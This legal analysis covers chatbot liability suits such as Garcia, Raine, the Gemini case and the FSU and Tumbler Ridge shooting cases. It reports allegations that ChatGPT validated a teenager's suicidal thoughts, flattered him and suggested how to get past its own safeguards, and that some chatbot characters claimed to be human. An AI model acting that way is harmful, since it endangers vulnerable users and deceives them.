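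Calvert, writing for AEI, argues that however Garcia framed it, the case "boils down to whether a chatbot's speech" caused harm. This is a strong criticism of her claims about suicide, sex and Characters that say they are human. It is weaker against her claim about the missing age check, since she could object to giving a child access even if adults had a right to the same conversation.

Her own lawyers sometimes blurred the distinction too. In the filing that Law360 describes, they said the issue was not only what the chatbot had done but also that the defendants had designed one they knew, or should have known, would do it. Every sentence a model writes results in some sense from its design. If that were enough, *Watters* and *James* would have no content left to protect.

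Practising lawyers tend to emphasise the part of the ruling that helped Garcia. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a practice guide, presents the case as confirmation that courts are extending a focus on function and design from social media to AI. The guide is right about the direction, but a single trial court order cannot confirm much about courts in general. Because the case settled, Conway never had to decide which evidence a jury could hear. The messages would probably have been the most powerful evidence at trial, and she would have had to tell jurors how to use them without treating the words themselves as the defect.

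### Google as the maker of a part

Google could have defeated the product claims even if Character.AI was a product. It denied making or distributing the app, and said Garcia had not identified any Google component in the app or any substantial role Google had played in adding one.

Conway accepted part of this, agreeing that Google had supplied no component if the founders had merely used technology similar to LaMDA, their earlier project at Google, and Google had made that technology public. She compared this with a case in which a generic drug maker copied another company's label, but that company had not supplied any part of the generic drug.

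But Garcia also alleged that the model was "invented and initially built at Google", that Google had contributed intellectual property, and that without Google's specialised chips Character.AI "wouldn't be a product". Conway thought this was enough to suggest that Google had helped integrate its technology into the app. She contrasted it with a case in which a car-seat maker had designed seats together with Saturn, the car brand, and the court did not consider this substantial participation in fitting them to the car.

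In her March 2025 filing, Garcia called Google a co-manufacturer and disputed its account of an arm's-length deal. Shazeer later supported Google's account in the statement that Garcia supplied to the Senate, saying that the 2023 cloud contract followed a competitive process in which Character Technologies had considered another provider. A jury might have found that persuasive, but Conway could not weigh such evidence on a motion to dismiss.

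Conway let the component theory against Google proceed on the allegation that integrating the language model had made the app defective, and she identified the defect as the model's human-like mannerisms. The lack of an age check and a reporting tool concerned the app, not the model. Google's liability as a component maker therefore depended heavily on the allegation that is hardest to classify as design. If a court treated the mannerisms as content, the theory would probably fail, which matters for other suppliers too.

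The aiding and abetting claim did not have the same problem, since Google could have knowingly helped distribute an app with other defects. Google objected that nobody can aid and abet a strict liability wrong, because strict liability does not require anyone to know about the defect. Conway disagreed, reasoning that a plaintiff can still prove that the company helping the manufacturer knew of the defect, even if the manufacturer need not have known. She also thought Google's services differed from those in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court refused to hold platforms liable for helping a terrorist group that had used them like any other customer. Garcia alleged that Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs.

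### Google's 2026 motion in San Jose

Google cannot say that someone else made Gemini, its chatbot. Fortune (2026) reported in March on the first lawsuit of this kind to target Gemini, which the Gavalas family filed in federal court in San Jose. The user who died was an adult. His father is suing through Jay Edelson, the lawyer who also represents the Raines.

Google moved to dismiss on 15 May, arguing that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are not suitable targets for products liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). It also said that the father had alleged no basis for his claims under California's unfair competition law.

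Because Gemini's replies are "dynamic," it is hard to treat a harmful one as a design defect. Every copy of a product shares a design defect, but Gemini generates a new reply each time, and the reply that harmed one user may never appear again. A plaintiff cannot compare that reply with a safer version, the way the owner of a heater without a tip-over switch could compare it with a heater that has one.

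Even so, a product can have a fixed design and variable behaviour. A car's brakes respond differently on every road, and courts can still ask whether the engineers designed them badly. The father could try to show that Gemini tends to respond dangerously to a certain kind of user, and that a different design would have made this less likely. Variable output also weakens the comparison with *Winter*, in which the publisher sold the same finished text to everyone. A chatbot's developer continues to control how the system writes, which looks more like a manufacturer's control over a product.

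In their reply, the plaintiffs denied that Gemini's output is speech and attacked Google's "deliberate design choices". They argued that the First Amendment does not give Google a right to sell a dangerous product just because the product imitates human language, as MLex reported in *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion.

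This case may be a harder test of the information argument than *Garcia* was. A federal judge in San Jose must normally follow the Ninth Circuit's reading of California law, including *Winter*, unless California's courts have since taken a different view. Because the user was an adult, the father also cannot rely on a missing age check, which is the easiest defect to separate from a chatbot's words.

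### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle part of the dispute by passing a law. At a hearing in September 2025, Garcia asked senators to protect state products liability law and to make clear that the First Amendment does not excuse exploiting children through AI products. Later that month, the two senators who led the hearing, Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, introduced the AI LEAD Act.

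The bill would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court over defective design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about safety. State attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue as well. States could keep or pass stronger protections.

If Congress classified chatbots as products, developers could no longer avoid product liability claims merely by arguing that a chatbot is a service or that software is intangible. The First Amendment defence would remain, because Congress cannot take away a constitutional right by calling speech a product. Courts would still need some way to separate a chatbot's words from the design that produced them.

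As of early December 2026 the bill had not become law. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, when Durbin retires from the Senate.

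## OpenAI's answer in Raine: misuse, terms of use and causation

In its 25 November 2025 answer to the Raines' complaint, OpenAI argued mainly about how Adam Raine had used ChatGPT and what had been happening in his life beforehand.

OpenAI attributed Adam Raine's death, at least in part, to his own "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations*. These terms do not all carry the same weight in law. OpenAI also wrote that this misuse caused or contributed to the harm "in whole or in part", so it can argue either that Adam's conduct was the only cause or that it was one of several.

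OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), published the same day, said the Raines had quoted "selective portions" of Adam's chats that needed more context. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, and added three weeks later that the family wanted to keep only some of them sealed. The statement does not mention free speech or whether ChatGPT is a product, and news reports on the answer focused on misuse, the terms of use and Adam's history. OpenAI raised both the free speech and product arguments in Florida in 2026.

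### Misuse that a maker should expect

Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse defeats a strict liability claim only if it was "so highly extraordinary" that the product's maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. The maker has to prove this. People who dry socks on an electric heater, for example, are misusing it, but heater companies know that people do this, and the law expects the companies to design for it.

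OpenAI therefore most needs to prove "unforeseeable use", which is probably the hardest item on its list. The company bans people from using ChatGPT for self-harm, and it would have little reason to do so unless it expected some to try. It also trained ChatGPT to direct users in distress to crisis services. The Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content.

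The company has a better argument about its safeguards. A developer can foresee that users will ask about suicide without foreseeing every way they might get past a refusal. Jess Miers, a law professor, told Reason that it is hard to justify liability when companies have "implemented reasonable safeguards and the user deliberately circumvents them". That argument depends on the safeguards being reasonable. The Raines allege that ChatGPT itself suggested a way around them, and a safeguard that a 16-year-old can talk his way past may be the defect they allege.

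Even foreseeable misuse can reduce the damages. In *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), a driver died after a crash threw him from his car, and his family blamed the door latch. There was evidence that he had been drinking and had not worn his seat harness or locked the door. The California Supreme Court held that juries should weigh such carelessness against the defect, even under strict liability. If a jury valued the Raines' loss at $10 million and assigned Adam 20 per cent of the fault, the family would receive $8 million.

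The jury would compare Adam with a reasonably careful 16-year-old of similar knowledge and experience, not with an adult. It would also have to consider whether OpenAI can blame Adam for poor judgement when his parents say that ChatGPT helped to damage his judgement.

### Whether the terms bind a teenager or his parents

OpenAI said Adam broke several of its rules. Users under 18 need a parent's or guardian's consent, and nobody may bypass ChatGPT's safety measures. OpenAI's policies also forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, according to images of the filing described by PC Gamer. TechSpot reported that the company also relied on a liability clause in which users promise not to treat output "as a sole source of truth or factual information".

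These terms are weak as a contract against the Raines. California's Family Code lets minors cancel most of their contracts, and if a minor dies, his heirs can do so. The parents also hold a wrongful death claim in their own right, and Adam could not sign it away by opening an account.

In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), a power tool case that established strict product liability in California, the state's Supreme Court refused to let manufacturers define their own responsibility for defective products by contract. That rule helps the family only if ChatGPT is a product. California courts enforce some agreements that waive negligence claims, so a developer that persuaded a court that its chatbot is not a product would also have a stronger defense in its terms of use, at least against adults.

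OpenAI could still use the terms as evidence that it warned users, or that Adam knew he was doing something forbidden. But they are a poor warning, because parents would not learn from a ban on using ChatGPT for self-harm that the chatbot might foster dependence or validate suicidal thoughts, as the Raines allege it did. As for parental consent, OpenAI did not introduce parental controls until September 2025, five months after Adam died.

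Disclaimers have worked for OpenAI before. In *Walters*, the radio host's libel case, the Georgia court found that, given ChatGPT's warnings, no reasonable person could have taken its output as stating actual facts, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026). But libel depends on readers taking a statement as fact, whereas the Raines mainly complain that ChatGPT encouraged their son, which a warning about accuracy hardly addresses.

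### What caused Adam's death

OpenAI said that Adam had shown risk factors for self-harm, including suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used ChatGPT. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had told it he repeatedly reached out to people in his life.

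None of this automatically defeats the claim. Under California law, the defendant's conduct or product must have been a substantial factor in the harm, but it need not have been the only one. A company that makes an existing illness worse can be liable for the worsening.

Suicide complicates the negligence claims. Under *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court decision, a negligent defendant is not liable if the person who died understood the act and could have controlled the impulse, but can be liable if the negligence caused a mental illness that made the impulse uncontrollable. Part of the case may depend on Adam's state of mind in his last weeks, which helps explain why OpenAI wants the court to read the full transcripts.

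The figure of 100 referrals is less impressive without a total to compare it with. Adam talked to ChatGPT for months, and his parents count 1,275 times that ChatGPT mentioned suicide in those conversations. A hotline number does little good if the next reply continues as before. Each referral also gives the family's case some support, because it suggests that OpenAI's system had detected signs of danger.

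In a reply covered in Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, the Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, said that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way the company had programmed it to act. He also said that OpenAI had twice changed its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, to require ChatGPT to engage in discussions of self-harm. If the Raines can prove that, the misuse defence will be much weaker, since a company can hardly call a conversation unintended after instructing its model to have it. The family also accuses OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about flattery and safety, and The Decoder notes that one of the company's developers had called the model "insufficiently aligned".

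### Section 230 and text that a model writes

OpenAI's answer also invoked Section 230, which Character Technologies had left out of its motion to dismiss. Congress passed the statute in 1996 with services that carry other people's posts in mind. To use it as a defense, a defendant must show that it runs an online service, that the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information, and that "another information content provider" supplied that information. Anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information counts as a provider of it. To decide whether a company helped develop the information, courts usually ask whether it materially contributed to what made the information unlawful.

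OpenAI's model generated the sentences that Adam's parents complain about, and those sentences were new, although OpenAI can say that other people wrote the training text and Adam wrote the prompts. Goldman, a law professor, has suggested that courts might treat a model and its user as "some kind of co-creators". That would not obviously help a developer, because a co-creator is partly responsible. Volokh, who distrusts juries with speech cases, took part in a Hoover Institution discussion, *Can AI Libel You* (2026), that covered why the statute does not protect AI-generated content.

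No court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's output. The closest rulings concern advertising tools. In March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court in San Francisco decided two cases in which scammers advertised Chinese penny stocks on Facebook and Instagram. The investors in *Bouck v. Meta* alleged that the scammers had used Meta's generative AI tools to make the ads. That allegation was enough to defeat Meta's Section 230 defense at the dismissal stage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Set to Face Fraudulent Pennystock Scam Advertisement Claims* (2026). Tushnet (2026), in *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, wrote that the ruling "should be raising flags in a lot of boardrooms".

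The other plaintiffs were financial professionals whom the ads falsely showed endorsing the stocks. In *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Seeborg dismissed their complaint but let them amend it. They had focused on how Meta's algorithms amplified the ads, and Goldman (2026) explains in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that the judge accepted Section 230 as a defence to that claim. Meta therefore kept its protection for spreading the ads, though for now it has none for helping to write them.

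A chatbot developer looks more exposed than Meta did in *Bouck*, because no scammer supplies a first draft of its output. But *Bouck* is weak authority. The court accepted an allegation about ad copy as true, and Goldman reports that Seeborg's court later dismissed the case because federal securities law displaced the investors' claims. Even so, Jonathan Blavin, who represented Character Technologies in *Garcia*, and Andrew Nguyen wrote that courts are becoming more reluctant to apply Section 230 early in a case when plaintiffs allege that AI tools contributed to unlawful content, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026).

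Some developers have avoided the question. Robert Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, sued Google after its chatbots allegedly generated false criminal accusations against him. Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had not properly alleged damages, publication to anyone else, or actual malice (knowing that a statement was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was). It did not rely on Section 230, and it assumed for the purposes of the motion that AI output can be defamatory. Judge Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, rejected all three arguments in July.

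The most relevant precedent for *Raine* may be *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023), because published California appeals decisions bind trial judges in San Francisco. According to Quinn Emanuel, the *Liapes* court found that Section 230 did not bar a discrimination claim over ad-delivery algorithms that allegedly made their own discriminatory decisions. The Raines can argue that ChatGPT's replies were even more clearly OpenAI's doing.

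Section 230 has also lost some of its procedural value in federal court. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that the statute is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Masnick and Beadon object in *section 230*, a collection of Techdirt posts, that the statute's main benefit was to end bad cases as early as possible.

### Defences that do not fit together

The federal rules allow a party to state as many defences as it has "regardless of consistency", and California courts also allow inconsistent defences. For example, a defendant sued over a dog bite can plead that the dog never bit anyone and, in case the jury disagrees, that the plaintiff provoked it. A defendant files its answer before it has seen most of the evidence and may lose a defence it leaves out.

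Several of the developers' arguments work well together. OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT is not a product, but that if it is one, Adam misused it. Developers can also invoke both listeners' rights and Section 230, since neither requires the developer to be the speaker.

If OpenAI claims a chatbot's output as its own expression, the argument FIRE and EFF made in support of Character Technologies, it cannot easily say that someone else supplied the message. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a suit over a child's death, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia reasoned from *Moody* that if a platform's curated feed is its own expressive product, recommending a video is the platform's own speech, and Section 230 does not cover it. A New York appeals court rejected that approach in *Patterson v. Meta* (2025). Both cases involved videos or posts that users had made. A chatbot developer has less room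 to argue that the speech is someone else's, since its own system writes the words.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* describes the gamble for AI companies. They are "doubly insulated" if output is speech and Section 230 also applies. But a court that took up the issue might rule that output is not speech, and the companies could lose both protections.

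The misuse defense also conflicts with any claim that the replies were OpenAI's own expression. To prove misuse, OpenAI has to show that Adam got replies it had tried to prevent, but to claim them as expression it would have to show that it meant to say something through them. The listener argument is awkward too, because OpenAI would be defending Adam's right to receive answers that its own rules forbade him to seek. A lawyer can reconcile that right with the rules, since the First Amendment limits the government and not a company's rules for its users, but a jury might not be persuaded.

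Judges can also hold a party to a position it has already won on, a doctrine called judicial estoppel. OpenAI is defending dozens of suits in several courts. If it won one by persuading a judge that ChatGPT's words were OpenAI's own speech, plaintiffs in the other suits would cite that ruling against its Section 230 defence.

### The Florida State University suits

Defenses based on misuse and terms of use help a developer much less when the person harmed never used the chatbot. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University, including Tiru Chabba. Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026 for negligence, battery, defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the accused student, Phoenix Ikner, plan the attack. Ikner has pleaded not guilty to murder. According to PBS, Joshi says OpenAI should have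 built in guardrails to alert someone when police might need to investigate.

Chabba had not accepted the terms of use or misused ChatGPT, so OpenAI turned to other defenses. In its September motion to dismiss, OpenAI said that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

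This is a stronger response to the claim that OpenAI should have alerted the police than to the design claim. For the design claim, Joshi can rely on Conway's reasoning about foreseeable risk in *Garcia*, which did not require Character Technologies to have known about Sewell in particular.

In a motion covering three suits over the shooting, OpenAI argued both that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) supports the company, arguing that ChatGPT seems to have given neutral information in reply to questions "not obviously asked with murderous intent". Such information is closer to the mushroom guide in *Winter* than to anything in *Garcia* or *Raine*, where the complaint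 is about a relationship rather than facts.

OpenAI has also raised the First Amendment. In October, Joshi replied that the company could not use it to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The leading precedent for liability is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), in which a federal appeals court let families sue the publisher of a murder manual. But that publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals. OpenAI has made no such concession, so its claim that it did not know about the plan supports both its speech defence and its argument about duty. No court appears to have ruled on any of these motions yet.

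OpenAI will find it harder to plead ignorance in the suits over the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. It had flagged and banned the attacker's account eight months earlier, and its staff had discussed whether to call the police, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's motion to dismiss. OpenAI denies having the special duty to warn that psychotherapists have when a patient threatens an identifiable person. California created that duty in *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), after a student told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman and then killed her.

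As in *Raine*, OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the chats selectively. It says ChatGPT refused the attacker's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. Those numbers may show that the safeguards often worked, but the plaintiffs can also use them to question how OpenAI understood the attacker's requests after ChatGPT had refused a thousand of them.
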